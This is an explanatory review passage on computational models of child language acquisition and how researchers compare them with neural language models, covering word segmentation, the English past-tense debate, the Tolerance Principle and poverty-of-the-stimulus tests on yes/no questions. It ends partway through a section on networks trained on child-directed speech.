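# Computational models of language acquisition and the evaluation of language models

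## What models of language acquisition are and how they are compared with language models

A computational model of language acquisition is a program that changes as it processes language, in a way meant to resemble how people learn a language. Researchers have written such programs since the 1960s. Most model children learning a first language (L1), and fewer model people learning another language later (L2).

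A language model is a system that assigns probabilities to text, usually by predicting the next word or a hidden one. Large language models run chatbots such as ChatGPT. Engineers built them for practical uses rather than to explain how children learn language, yet they learn much of English grammar from text alone. Linguists and psychologists have therefore begun to compare them with children, to learn about both children and the models.

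### What a model has to specify

Gaps in a theory of learning can be hard to notice when the theory is stated only in words. Pearl (2021) gives this as a reason for modelling, because a program makes every component of the theory explicit. The researcher can then check whether the theory works and which component makes it work. Mathematical studies of learning broadly agree on what those components are. Pearl (2026), in *Building Theories of Acquisition Using Quantitative Approaches*, lists the input, the hypotheses the child can consider, how the child updates them, the length of the learning period and the knowledge the child should end up with.

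One example is the problem of finding words in speech. Speakers leave no regular gaps between words, so infants must work out where the boundaries fall. Experiments in the 1990s showed that eight-month-olds can pick three-syllable words out of two minutes of an unbroken artificial language, apparently by tracking how often one syllable follows another. In "prettybaby", the second syllable of "pretty" follows the first more reliably than "ba" follows "pretty", and this dip suggests a boundary. Yang (2004), in *Universal Grammar, statistics or both?*, tested the idea with a program on 226,178 words of real speech to children, written as syllables with the spaces removed. The program, which could already recognise syllables, placed a boundary at every dip. Only 41.6% of the words it extracted were correct, and it found only 23.3% of the words that were there. Adults talking to children use mostly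 one-syllable words, and a string of these has no dips. When Yang added the knowledge that a word carries only one main stress, the two figures rose to 73.5% and 71.2%.

The stress rule is an inductive bias, meaning anything that makes a learner prefer one generalisation over another that fits the same data. Every learner has such biases, but researchers disagree about how much of a child's bias is specific to language. The best-known argument that much of it must be language-specific is the poverty of the stimulus, which holds that children's input is too limited to explain what they learn.

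Dupoux (2016), in *Cognitive science in the era of artificial intelligence*, describes learning as one step repeated many times. The child's knowledge at time t is a grammar G(t), and a learning function L combines it with the input I(t) to produce the next grammar:

G(t+1) = L(G(t), I(t))

Children do not learn from everything they hear, so Pearl separates the input from the "intake", the part a child learns from. Her example is a mother who asks, "Why did you think it was a good idea to draw on the wall?" A child who focuses on the drawing may think the mother is asking why they drew on the wall, not why they thought it was a good idea, and will then learn from an interpretation she did not intend.

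### Four families of model

Connectionist networks have been influential in cognitive science since the mid-1980s. Frank, Monaghan and Tsoukala describe them in *Neural network models of language acquisition and processing* as large numbers of simple, nearly identical units joined into a network, an idea inspired by the brain. Each unit receives activation from other units or from outside and passes some on. The network's knowledge is stored in the strengths of the connections, called weights. For example, a small network might receive "the dog" and have to produce the next word, "barks". The training procedure shifts every weight slightly, so that the same input would produce "barks" a little more strongly. After training on many sentences, "dog" and "cat" produce similar patterns of activation because they appear in similar places, although nobody has labelled either word a noun.

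Bayesian learners start with explicit hypotheses, assign each a probability, and revise the probabilities as they receive sentences. For example, a child might consider two hypotheses about English: speakers leave out the subject half the time, or they never do. Suppose the child starts out 90% sure of the first hypothesis, then hears ten sentences, all with subjects. The probability of all ten having subjects is 1 in 1,024 under the first hypothesis and 1 under the second. By Bayes' rule, the child should now be about 99% sure that English requires subjects. The child needs no correction to learn this, because the absence of subjectless sentences is evidence. *The probabilistic analysis of language acquisition* (Hsu and Chater, 2010) proves that, for a wide class of languages, a learner can use samples alone to recover the exact process that generates the sentences. Such results show what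 an ideal learner could learn from the input, but they don't show whether a child could carry out the calculation.

Grammar-based learners choose among the possible grammars of human languages. In Yang's version, each grammar has a probability. For every sentence, the learner picks a grammar at random according to those probabilities and tries to analyse the sentence with it, then raises that grammar's probability if the analysis succeeds and lowers it if it fails. Yang used this model to explain why English-speaking children up to about three say things like "Tickles me", with no subject. On his account, they still sometimes use a grammar like that of Chinese, in which speakers can drop a subject that is clear from the topic. Almost every English sentence also fits that grammar. The exceptions are sentences with a dummy subject, such as "There is a toy on the floor", which Yang estimates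 make up only about 1.2% of what adults say to children.

In this model, the error lasts because evidence against it is rare. In the simplest form of the update, each success or failure moves a probability by a fixed fraction γ of the distance it has left to go. If the English-type grammar has probability p, it gains on average γ × 0.012 × (1 − p) per sentence, so doubling the number of dummy subjects would double the speed of learning. Yang compared this prediction with the ages at which children settle five points of grammar. Children learn very early to put question words at the front of the sentence, for which 25% of the input provides evidence. They learn the obligatory subject in English and the position of the verb in German and Dutch at about three, each with evidence in 1.2% of the input. They learn a rule about long-distance questions, with evidence in 0.2%, after four. Five points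 are a small sample, though the two with equal evidence are learned at strikingly similar ages.

Yang argued that slips in performance could not explain the pattern of dropped subjects. In the transcripts of one boy, Adam, only 6 of 215 questions about an object lacked a subject ("Who hit?"), while 114 of his 120 subjectless questions were like "Where going?". Chinese has the same asymmetry. Dey and Sakas (2025), in *Performance and competence intertwined*, give performance a larger role. They modified Yang's learner and added a measure of how often children mistake commands, which have no subject in English, for statements. Their simulations support the view that such mistakes contribute to a temporary grammar in which subjects are optional.

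Neural language models are the newest family and descend from the connectionist one. *Bigger is not always better* (Wilcox, Hu and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers first developed such networks to model human thought, and that the later commercial success of language models has largely hidden this origin. Today's models differ from the networks of the 1980s mainly in size and training data. A speech network from 1988 had 8,000 adjustable weights, while today's models have billions. They also train on ordinary text, whereas the early networks often trained on small sets of examples made for the purpose.

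### Surprisal and minimal pairs

A language model is trained to predict the next word in a text. It computes a probability for every word that could come next, then receives the actual word. The standard measure of error is surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual word. For example, suppose that after "The children fed the", a model gives "ducks" a probability of 1/8 and "bridge" a probability of 1/1,024. With logarithms to base 2, the surprisal is 3 bits for "ducks" and 10 bits for "bridge". After each batch of text, the training procedure adjusts the model's weights to lower the average surprisal. Researchers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, at intervals during training, which lets them track what it has learned and when.

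Researchers can test a model's grammar without training it for the test. They use minimal pairs, which are two sentences that differ in one grammatical point, such as "These casseroles disgust Kayla" and "These casseroles disgusts Kayla". The probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it, so researchers can add up the surprisals of the words and compare the totals. Suppose the first two words total 20 bits in both sentences, "disgust" has a surprisal of 9 bits and "disgusts" 12, and "Kayla" has 14 in both. The totals are 43 and 46 bits, so the grammatical sentence is eight times as probable and the model gets the pair right. A smaller margin would count the same. Accuracy is the share of pairs the model gets right, and guessing yields 50%.

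That pair comes from BLiMP, a benchmark with 67 types of English minimal pair and 1,000 pairs of each type. According to Warstadt and Bowman (2022), in *What Artificial Neural Networks Can Tell Us About Human Language Acquisition*, the method's advantages include that the two sentences are closely matched in length and word frequency, and that people's choices between such sentences are highly reproducible. The human reference score comes from 20 paid adults. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reports that they agreed with the benchmark roughly 90% of the time individually and 96% of the time when their answers were pooled. To support using adults as a comparison in research about children, the paper cites evidence that children process syntax much as adults do by the age of five.

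A harder objection, which they take from Leivada and colleagues, is that people can judge a sentence on its own, so the paired test requires less of the model than speakers can do. A BLiMP score therefore measures whether a model ranks paired sentences correctly, but cannot show that it separates grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones in general.

### Records of children's language

Researchers draw their data on children mostly from two collections. One is CHILDES, the main archive of transcribed conversations between children and the adults around them. Modellers use its child-directed speech as training text, and it also records what children said, including their errors. Its American and British English material contains about 20 million words, which is roughly what an average four- or five-year-old has heard, according to Warstadt and Bowman. Bazin and colleagues warn that many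 studies treat the archive as pure child-directed speech, although a significant part of it is the children's own speech. The archive also leaves out most of what children overhear.

The other collection, Wordbank, is a database of vocabulary in many languages. It pools completed CDIs (Communicative Development Inventories), checklists on which parents mark the words their child understands or says. Researchers can use these to compute a word's age of acquisition, the age at which half of all children know it. If 30% of children say "shoe" at 16 months and 50% at 18 months, its age of acquisition is 18 months. The equivalent measure for a language model, also called age of acquisition, is the point in training at which the word counts as learned, for instance when its surprisal has fallen to a set level. A parent who ticks "shoe" has usually heard the child use it about shoes, whereas low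 surprisal means only that the model gives the word a high probability in the right sentences.

### The data gap

Children need far less language than large language models receive. One study of American homes found that children hear between 3 and 11 million words a year, counting all speech around them, and a later one put the range at about 2 to 7 million. Warstadt and Bowman extend these rates to puberty and estimate a total of between tens of millions and a hundred million words. Some children learn language with much less speech addressed to them than others. Dupoux estimates that adults have spoken between 8 and 44 million words to a child by the age of four, depending on the community. Among the Tsimane of Bolivia, children hear less than a minute of such speech per waking hour.

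Wilcox and colleagues note that Meta trained Llama 3 on as many as 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). That is 150,000 times the upper estimate of 100 million words for a childhood, and 1.5 million times a low estimate of 10 million. *Bridging the data gap between children and AI models* (Frank, 2025) puts the general gap between children's and models' input at three to four orders of magnitude at least, and sometimes six. According to *Brains over Bots*, from the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics, a person who learned language at ChatGPT's rate would need 92,000 years.

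The ratio is only a rough guide to how efficiently children and language models learn, because their input differs. Children also have sight, touch, tone of voice and partners who answer them, while language models have edited prose with the words already separated and punctuated. Learning grammar also takes fewer than 15 trillion tokens, since commercial models need much of that text for facts and skills that no child has. A gap remains, however. In results that Warstadt and Bowman summarise, a model trained on about 30 billion words came within two percentage points of human accuracy in 6 of BLiMP's 12 categories, while models trained on 100 million words did so in at most 2. One aim of the BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition to train models on about as many words as a child receives, is to narrow that gap.

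### What researchers can compare

Comparisons between children and language models fall under five headings.

| Compared | In people | In language models |
|---|---|---|
| Final ability | Judgements by adults or older children | Accuracy on minimal pairs after training |
| Input needed | Words heard by a given age | Words of training text needed to reach a given score |
| Order of learning | Ages at which children master words or constructions | Checkpoints at which the model does |
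| Speed of learning | How fast ability grows from month to month | How steeply the learning curve rises |
| Errors on the way | Mistakes in transcripts and experiments | Wrong forms that a half-trained model produces or finds probable |

Most early work looked at final ability, which is the weakest evidence that a model learns like a child, because very different learners can reach the same ability. The classical mathematical definition of successful learning sets no time limit, so a learner that needed a million years would pass, as Dupoux remarks. The order in which models learn things and the errors they make distinguish them better. A Bayesian learner and Yang's learner may both conclude that English requires subjects, but a model of English-speaking children must also go through a period of omitting them, as in "Tickles me", and gradually stop.

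To compare how fast models and children learn, researchers can plot a model's progress against training steps or words of text, and a child's against age in months or an estimate of words heard. The choice matters because children's milestones depend only weakly on the amount of input. Infants can differ more than tenfold in how much speech they hear, yet they all begin to babble in syllables between 6 and 10 months. Dupoux calculates that if the onset of babbling depended only on the amount of input, some children would start at 6 months and others at 5 years.

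Dupoux says a test should measure what it claims to measure, give stable results, and be suitable for adults, children and machines. The last condition is hard to meet. Infants cannot follow instructions, so experimenters infer what infants know from where and how long they look. Language models have no looking time, so researchers must decide which of a model's numbers to use instead.

### What the comparison is for

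Some researchers want to prove that a piece of grammar is learnable. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) separates two claims that people often confuse: that no statistical learner could acquire grammar without innate knowledge of it, and that children could not do so from the input they actually get. A model trained on trillions of words can refute the first claim, but only a model with a child's resources bears on the second. To test such claims, Warstadt and Bowman propose removing evidence from the training text, for example by deleting every sentence as deeply nested as "I think you know that John told the lawyer where the girl lives", and then checking whether the model still chooses "lives" over "live". If it does, and if it had no other advantage over a child, children do not need those sentences either. Failure would be much harder to interpret, because the model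 also lacked sight, hearing and social interaction. Success would not rule out an innate bias, because children may have one that they could do without.

Reverse-engineering is more ambitious. Dupoux wants a system that works at full scale, learns from input as close as possible to what reaches an infant's senses, and matches children on a battery of tests at every age. He calls a human and a machine "cognitively indistinguishable" on a set of tests when their results overlap numerically. This standard covers what the learner knows at each point, but not how a brain stores it. Most current language models don't meet the input requirement because they learn from text instead of speech.

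The comparison can also serve to evaluate the language model itself. Linzen (2019), in *Response to Pater*, argues that linguists can help engineers by specifying which abilities a language system should have and designing controlled experiments to test for them. Research on children adds a detailed record of how successful learners acquire these abilities. For this purpose, the model need not be limited to the number of words a child hears, and a failure is more conclusive. If a model trained on 100 million words cannot form questions correctly, that shows a limitation of the model, but it is only weak evidence about what children are born with, because the model may lack something else that children have.

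## The English past tense

Most English verbs form the past tense by adding "-ed", but about 180 irregular verbs form it in other ways, such as changing a vowel ("come", "came") or switching to another word ("go", "went"). Children often use irregular forms correctly at first. Later they start to say "goed" and "comed" alongside the correct forms, and over several years they stop. Psychologists call these errors overregularisation, and describe the learning curve as U-shaped because performance falls and then recovers.

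The errors interest modellers because children do not hear "goed" from adults and so cannot be copying it. Children can also inflect words they have never heard. In 1958 Jean Berko gave children invented verbs such as "rick" and asked for the past tense. Children in kindergarten and first grade produced a regular form like "ricked" 51% of the time. Researchers call this kind of test a wug test, after another of her invented words. On the traditional account, children store forms like "went" in memory from the start and later work out a separate rule, "add -ed". Connectionists replied that a single network could produce both behaviours without containing a rule.

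### How often children say "goed"

*Overregularization in language acquisition* (1992), by Marcus, Pinker and colleagues, covers 11,521 irregular past-tense forms from the speech of 83 children. The median rate of errors such as "goed" was 2.5%, and the rate stayed roughly constant from the age of two into the school years. These transcripts do not support the stage that textbooks used to describe, in which "goed" replaced "went".

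Some children made far more errors than others. *Overregularization* (Marcus, Ullman and colleagues, 1990), an earlier report on 69 children, found an error rate of 23% for a boy called Abe. He said "went" 113 times, "goed" 53 times and "wented" 4 times, and in his worst month he got half of his irregular verbs wrong. Another boy, Adam, had a monthly error rate that never exceeded 6%.

When errors are this rare, a child may produce none in the early transcripts by chance. To check whether performance declines, Marcus and colleagues counted the correct forms before each child's first error. Adam produced 424. If his error rate had been constant at his overall 1.8%, the probability of such a run would be (1 − 0.018)^424, less than one in a thousand. Sarah's run of 253 was similarly improbable. Eve made her first error after only eight correct forms, so her transcripts don't show whether her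 performance declined. At least two of the children therefore show a shallow U-shape.

A low overall error rate can also hide verbs that a child gets wrong for a long time. *More overregularizations after all* argues that most children's overall rates would be low even if they considered "comed" a genuine alternative to "came", and reports substantial periods of error in Abe, Adam and Sarah. Abe, for example, got "said" right 277 times out of 280, but "came" only 19 times out of 73. Researchers should therefore compare a model with children verb by verb as well as on the overall rate.

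### A network without rules

Rumelhart and McClelland's *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs* (1986) started the debate. It describes a network trained to turn the sound of a verb into the sound of its past tense. The network had no list of words, no rule and no label for irregular verbs.

The network needed a fixed set of units that are on or off, but a word is an ordered string of any length. Rumelhart and McClelland therefore broke each word into overlapping groups of three sounds. With # marking the edge of a word, "came" becomes #-k-ay, k-ay-m and ay-m-#. English has so many possible groups that the network would have needed about two billion connections, so they described the groups by features of the sounds, such as "stop consonant, then vowel, then nasal consonant", and kept 460 of these combinations. They also switched on many similar combinations for each word, so that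 learning about one verb would affect verbs that sound like it.

The network had 460 input units for the verb and 460 output units for its past tense. Every input unit connected to every output unit, which makes 211,600 weights, all starting at zero. For each output unit, the program added up the weights from the active input units to get a total, called net. The unit then switched on with probability

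p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(net − θ)/T))

where θ is the unit's threshold and T controls how random the outcome is. In a small demonstration network with T = 15 and θ = 0, a total of 45 gave a probability of about 95%.

After each verb, the training procedure compared every output unit with the correct past tense. If a unit was off and should have been on, the procedure added 1 to each weight from an active input unit and lowered the threshold by 1. If a unit was on and should have been off, it did the reverse. If a unit was in the right state, its weights and threshold did not change.

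Rumelhart and McClelland trained the network in two phases. They began with ten very frequent verbs, eight of them irregular, and presented each ten times. They then added 410 verbs, 334 of them regular, and presented all 420 another 190 times. They assumed that children first learn the past tenses of the most frequent verbs, which are mostly irregular, and later add many regular ones.

The network did well on the ten verbs at first. When the new verbs arrived, hundreds of regular examples pushed the weights towards "-ed". Since "come" used many of the same weights, the network could favour "comed" over "came". From about the 11th to the 30th round, regularised forms of the frequent irregular verbs were stronger overall than the correct ones. Once the network made few errors on regular verbs, those verbs changed the weights little, and the corrections for irregular verbs could build up. By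 the end it made almost no errors on the 420 verbs.

The network also resembled children in some finer details. Preschoolers often leave verbs ending in "t" or "d" unchanged in the past tense, and the network tended to do the same. Like children, it regularised verbs such as "blow" more than verbs such as "feel" and "catch". Errors like "wented" also became more common relative to errors like "goed" as training went on. The change in vocabulary alone does not explain these similarities.

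### Pinker and Prince's objections

*On Language and Connectionism* (Pinker and Prince, 1988) criticised nearly every part of the model. Several of its objections concerned how the model represented sounds. In the Australian language Oykangand, "albal" means "straight" and "albalbal" means "ramrod straight", but both words break down into the same set of three-sound groups. "Slit" and "silt", by contrast, have no group in common, although they contain the same sounds. The network could also learn to reverse a word, turning "pit" into "tip", as easily as it could learn to copy one. No known language forms words by reversal, so the model failed to explain why some patterns do not occur.

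Pinker and Prince also argued that the model missed connections between English word endings. The regular past tense ending sounds like "t" in "walked", "d" in "jogged" and "id" in "patted", depending on the sound before it. The plural ending varies in the same way in "hawks", "dogs" and "hoses", and so do several other endings. A speaker who has learned a general fact about English sounds can apply it to all of them. A speaker with a separate network for each ending would have to relearn the pattern for each one.

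The network also received only the sound of a verb. "Ring" and "wring" sound the same, so it could not learn both "rang" and "wrung" as their past tenses. The same limitation affects verbs made from nouns, which are regular even when they sound like an irregular verb. For example, people say that an ice hockey player "high-sticked" an opponent, not "high-stuck".

The network did worse on new verbs than on those it was trained on. Rumelhart and McClelland tested it on 72 new regular verbs. For six of them, including "jump", no answer was strong enough to pass the threshold for a response. They reported that the correct form passed for 60 of the other 66. Pinker and Prince counted 24 failures out of 72, because they included the six verbs without an answer and every verb for which a wrong form also passed. The wrong forms included "membled" for "mailed" and "toureder" for "toured", which are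 unlike children's errors.

Pinker and Prince traced part of this weakness to the lack of a symbol standing for any verb. A rule can add "-ed" to a verb whatever it sounds like, but the network could only transfer what it had learned about particular sounds. *Generalisation of regular and irregular morphological patterns* tested this difference on people. Participants readily accepted "splung" as the past tense of "spling", which resembles existing irregular verbs, but did not accept "nust" for "nist". Similarity did not seem to matter for the regular ending, and they added "-ed" to the odd-sounding "ploamph" as readily as to "plip". The 1986 network was much more sensitive to how closely a new verb resembled familiar ones, even for regular endings.

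Rules could also explain some of the model's successes. Pinker and Prince sketched a program that proposes rules, strengthens each one whenever a verb fits it, and lets them compete. Like the network, it would apply "-ed" to irregular verbs for a time. They concluded that neither the network's behaviour on verbs ending in "t" or "d" nor the order in which it learned the irregular classes was evidence for networks over rules.

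Pinker and Prince's most damaging objection was to the training vocabulary, which changed from 20% regular verbs to 80% at exactly the point where the model's errors began. They found no such change in the transcripts of Adam, Eve and Sarah, in which about half of the different verbs were regular before, during and after the first errors. A shortage of regular words also cannot explain why children start saying "foots" after they have already said "feet". Most English plurals are regular from the start, yet Adam said "feet" nine times in the transcripts before his first "foots".

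Sampson objected that small samples miss rare verbs, which are mostly regular, so the true share of regular verbs might have risen unnoticed. *Overregularization in language acquisition* tested for this with more data and found no link between the errors and increases in the number or proportion of regular verbs, either in children's vocabularies or in what children and parents said. This makes the 1986 explanation of the U-shape very hard to defend.

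Errors can distinguish learners that reach the same final accuracy, but only if the errors arise from input like a child's. Rumelhart and McClelland's training schedule caused the downturn in their model's accuracy on irregular verbs. Their model therefore shows that a single network can overregularise, but not that children do so for the same reason.

Marcus and colleagues proposed that children say "goed" when they fail to recall "went" in time and apply the rule instead. This fits their finding that children make fewer errors on a verb if their parents use its irregular form more often. The errors begin around the time children stop saying things like "Yesterday I walk" and start marking the past tense reliably. Marcus and colleagues kept one connectionist idea, that irregular verbs support similar-sounding ones in memory.

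### When a pattern becomes a rule

If children form the past tense by rule, they must first discover that adding "-ed" is a rule and that changing "sing" to "sang" is not. Under Yang's Tolerance Principle, a rule that could apply to N words is worth having only if it has at most N/ln N exceptions, where ln is the natural logarithm.

The formula comes from comparing two ways of finding a verb's past tense. In the first, a speaker with a rule checks a list of e exceptions one at a time, from the most frequent down, and applies the rule if the verb is not there, so every regular verb takes e steps. In the second, a speaker without a rule searches a list of all N verbs. Yang assumes that the second most frequent verb is half as common as the first, the third is a third as common, and so on, so an average search takes N/(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N) steps, which is roughly N/ln N. The rule saves time as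 long as e stays below about that number.

For 100 verbs, the limit is 100/4.61, or about 22 exceptions. For 1,000 verbs, it is 1,000/6.91, or about 145. The permitted share of exceptions falls from 22% to about 14% as the vocabulary grows. A speaker who knows all 180 irregular verbs would need to know about 1,300 verbs in total for "-ed" to qualify.

Yang, Kathryn Schuler and Elissa Newport later tested the principle by teaching children an artificial language with nine nouns, for which the limit is 4.1 exceptions. Children who learned five regular nouns and four exceptions extended the regular ending to new nouns, while children who learned three regular nouns and six exceptions mostly did not. The result fits the principle, but it also fits a simpler account in which children adopt a pattern when more than half of the words follow it.

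Applying the formula to English is harder because nobody knows exactly which verbs a child has learned. If half of them are irregular, as Pinker and Prince's counts suggest, "-ed" can qualify only while the child knows seven verbs or fewer. Even the 420 verbs used to train the 1986 network include 84 irregular ones, more than the limit of about 70. Many regular verbs may well be missing from the transcripts, as Sampson argued, and a fuller count could bring the number of irregular verbs within the limit. But researchers must then decide how to estimate vocabulary before they look at the errors, because otherwise they can adjust the estimate until the prediction succeeds.

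The formula also makes a rule either available or unavailable, with nothing in between. McClelland and Patterson, in *Rules or Connections in Past-Tense Inflections*, identify suddenness as a point of disagreement between Pinker's account and a connectionist one. Pinker's account predicts that children acquire the regular ending suddenly and apply it uniformly, while a connectionist account predicts gradual learning that depends on a verb's sound and meaning.

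### Newer networks and invented verbs

Looking back after 25 years, Seidenberg and Plaut (2012) thought it unclear who had won the debate. Work on later networks had not settled whether the U-shape could arise without a sudden change in vocabulary. Plunkett and Marchman, in *U-shaped learning and frequency effects in a multi-layered perceptron*, trained a network with an extra layer of units on patterns modelled on the English past tense. Marcus and colleagues objected that the network's accuracy started well below 100% and mostly rose, with only small dips, whereas children start with a long correct period.

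Meanwhile, engineers developed networks that could handle strings of any length. Kirov and Cotterell (2018) applied one of these, an encoder-decoder network, to the past tense in *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory*. Its encoder processes the verb one sound at a time and represents each sound in its context. Its decoder then produces the past tense one sound at a time, using the encoder's representations and the sounds it has already produced. The probability of "sacked", for example, is the product of the probabilities of its four sounds and of stopping after the last one.

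This design removes the objections about three-sound groups, because it preserves the order of the sounds. Kirov and Cotterell concluded that such networks learn the correct generalisations and often make humanlike errors. They also reported a smaller version of the U-shape, in which the network switches between correct and regularised forms of individual irregular verbs during training. Plunkett and Marchman had described similar switching in children. Other objections still apply. For example, a network that receives only the sound of a verb can't tell "ring" from "wring".

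Kirov and Cotterell also presented evidence that their network handled invented verbs as people do. Invented verbs are a stricter test than real ones because they have no correct past tense to memorise. If most people prefer "splinged" but many accept "splung", a good model should reproduce that balance.

Corkery, Matusevych and Goldwater (2019), in *Are we there yet?*, trained the same kind of encoder-decoder network several times and found that its agreement with human judgements varied between runs, so a single run could give a misleadingly good or bad result. They then treated each run as one participant and pooled the answers, as psychologists do with people. The match was still not strong, and an older rule-based model did better. This remained true when they changed the training method or the measure of agreement. The network had largely solved the engineering problem, but it was not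 yet a good model of how people choose between past-tense forms.

### Invented words in language models

Large language models learn word endings as a by-product of predicting text, without training on pairs such as "walk" and "walked". In *Counting the Bugs in ChatGPT's Wugs*, Weissweiler, Hofmann and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT a version of Berko's test in English, German, Tamil and Turkish, using newly invented words so that the answers could not have been in its training text. ChatGPT did far worse than systems built for the task, especially in English. This result for a 2023 model is now historical, but it shows that a model could write fluently without mastering word endings. A high score would not have proved humanlike learning, since even untrained networks can do well on some tests with invented words.

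It is hard to tell from regular patterns whether a language model adds endings by rule or by analogy with stored examples, because both methods give the same answer. *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models* (2024) therefore examines nouns formed from English adjectives. Adjectives in "-able" usually take "-ity", as in "availability", and those in "-ish" take "-ness", as in "selfishness". Adjectives in "-ive" and "-ous" are less predictable.

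The researchers studied GPT-J, a language model whose training text is public. They fitted two cognitive models to that text, one that learns rules and one that works by analogy, and compared each model's choices for invented adjectives with GPT-J's. Both models matched GPT-J about equally well where English is regular, but the analogical model matched it much better where English varies. GPT-J's preferences also depended on how often individual words appeared in its training text, even for the regular patterns, which a rule would not predict.

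This method improves on comparing scores because both cognitive models learned from the same text as the language model and differed only in how they generalised. Earlier research had also explained people's choices between "-ity" and "-ness" by analogy, so the result alone doesn't show that GPT-J differs from people. The past tense is harder to explain by analogy, since people add "-ed" to "ploamph" as readily as to "plip".

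## Yes/no questions and the poverty of the stimulus

English speakers can turn "The boy is happy" into the question "Is the boy happy?" by moving "is" to the front. The sentence "The boy who is smiling is happy" contains "is" twice, so a learner has to know which one to move. Moving the second "is", which belongs to the main clause, gives the correct question, "Is the boy who is smiling happy?" Moving the first gives "Is the boy who smiling is happy?", which English speakers reject.

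Linguists describe this as a choice between two rules. The hierarchical rule moves the main clause's auxiliary, a helping verb such as "is", "can" or "did". To apply it, a learner must know that "the boy who is smiling" forms a single phrase. The linear rule moves the first auxiliary, so the learner needs to know only the order of the words. Both rules produce short questions such as "Is the boy happy?", so these don't help a child choose between them. Noam Chomsky argued from such examples that children are born with a preference for hierarchical rules, and yes/no questions became a standard test case for the poverty of the stimulus.

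### The argument and the objections to it

Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, break the argument into five steps:

1. Children have to pick the correct rule from several possible ones.
2. Their input does not contain enough evidence to rule out the others.
3. They reliably pick the correct rule anyway.
4. It is not obvious how a general-purpose learner could do this.
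5. Children must therefore have innate biases that are specific to language.

Researchers have challenged every step. Step 1 may misdescribe the task, because a child does not have to form a question by rearranging a statement. The child already knows whether the question is about being happy or about smiling, and this meaning could guide the choice of word.

Most of the dispute concerns step 2. A single question such as "Is the boy who is smiling happy?" is evidence against the linear rule. Geoffrey Pullum and Barbara Scholz (2002) found such sentences in the *Wall Street Journal*, in literature and arguably in speech to children, as Yedetore, Linzen and colleagues (2023) recount in *How poor is the stimulus?* Julie Legate and Charles Yang (2002) replied that a few examples are not enough. They estimated that such sentences make up less than 0.1% of what adults say to children. They compared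 these with the dummy-subject sentences that teach children not to drop subjects, which are more than ten times as common, even though children learn both rules at roughly the same age.

Even a small percentage of the sentences a child hears can be a large number of examples. American children hear at least 10 million words by age three. At five words per sentence, that is 2 million sentences, and 0.1% of them would be 2,000 examples. Such counts cannot establish how many examples are enough, because that depends on the learner.

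The evidence for step 3 comes mainly from an experiment by Stephen Crain and Mineharu Nakayama (1987), who prompted children to ask questions of this kind. Children under about four and a half got 38% right, and older children got 80% right. Many of the errors repeated the auxiliary, as in "Is the boy who is smiling is happy?" A child who says this may have copied either "is", so the error is consistent with the hierarchical rule but doesn't prove that the child follows it. A later study found errors that fit the linear rule, but they were rare.

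The main objection to step 4 is that children also hear indirect evidence. Many other sentences show that English groups words into phrases. In "The boy who is smiling wants it", for example, "wants" agrees with "boy" despite the words between them. A learner could conclude from such sentences that English rules generally depend on phrases, and apply this to questions.

Even if the first four steps hold, step 5 does not follow from them. They support some bias towards hierarchical structure, but that bias need not be specific to language and could also apply to, for example, what a child sees.

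### A Bayesian reply

Amy Perfors, Joshua Tenenbaum and Terry Regier (2011) turned the point about indirect evidence into a model. The hypotheses of their Bayesian learner are whole grammars. For a grammar G and the sentences D that the child has heard, Bayes' rule gives:

P(G | D) ∝ P(D | G) × P(G)

The prior, P(G), is higher for shorter grammars. The likelihood, P(D | G), is the probability that the grammar would produce exactly the sentences in D. A grammar that also permits many other sentences spreads its probability over those as well, which lowers its likelihood. The best grammar is therefore short but does not permit much more than people say.

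For example, suppose that every sentence in a small language consists of a noun phrase, a verb and another noun phrase, and that there are four kinds of noun phrase, which allows 16 sentence patterns. One grammar lists each pattern the child has heard. Another has five rules, one for sentences and four for noun phrases. If each listed pattern or rule takes 10 bits to encode, a grammar's total is the bits for its patterns or rules plus the surprisal of each distinct pattern heard. The grammar with the lower total is more probable.

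| Patterns heard | Grammar that lists patterns | Grammar with phrase rules |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40 + 4 × 2 = 48 bits | 50 + 4 × 4 = 66 bits |
| 12 | 120 + 12 × 3.58 = 163 bits | 50 + 12 × 4 = 98 bits |

After four patterns, the list is more probable than the phrase rules. After twelve, the list is so long that the phrase rules are much more probable. They also permit the four patterns that the child has never heard.

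Perfors and colleagues applied this method to speech addressed to Adam, one of the children in the past-tense studies. The learner selected simpler grammars without phrases when it had little data, and a hierarchical grammar when it had more. The hierarchical grammar could analyse questions like "Is the boy who is smiling happy?" even though the data contained no such questions.

The researchers had included hierarchical grammars among the learner's hypotheses and replaced each word with its part of speech, so the learner did not have to invent phrase structure or work out which words were nouns. The model therefore shows that a learner who can consider both kinds of grammar does not need an innate preference for the hierarchical kind.

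Robert Berwick, Chomsky and two colleagues objected that this leaves the original problem unsolved. The question "Is the boy who is smiling happy?" can only be about whether the boy is happy, not whether he is smiling. A grammar that merely permits the question does not explain which statement it corresponds to.

### Networks trained on speech to children

Neural networks offer another way to test step 4, because nobody gives them a list of grammars, but the results depend heavily on the test. In 2005, Florencia Reali and Morten Christiansen showed that a program that used only which words tend to follow each other could choose the correct question over the incorrect one. The incorrect question, "Is the boy who smiling is happy?", contains "who smiling", which people hardly ever say, whereas the correct one contains "who is", which is common. Later work found that the program failed on other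 types of sentence.

Yedetore and colleagues designed a stricter test. They took 9.6 million words from the North American part of CHILDES, excluding the children's own speech, and trained two kinds of language model on 90% of them. An LSTM processes one word at a time and carries a summary of the earlier words forward, while a Transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, can draw on each earlier word directly. Neither has a built-in preference for hierarchical rules. Both learned to predict the text well, and most training runs scored above 90% on most points of grammar in a separate set of minimal pairs.

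For yes/no questions, each model chose among six candidates instead of two. For "The dog who has seen a boy did try", each candidate began with either "has" or "did" and left out the first auxiliary, the main auxiliary or neither from its original place. The correct question, "Did the dog who has seen a boy try?", was the second-rarest choice. The models most often chose "Has the dog who has seen a boy try?" Two of the six candidates, the correct question and the one that repeats "did", are consistent with a hierarchical rule. Together they made up 26% of the LSTMs' choices and 27% of the Transformers', less than the 33% expected from guessing.

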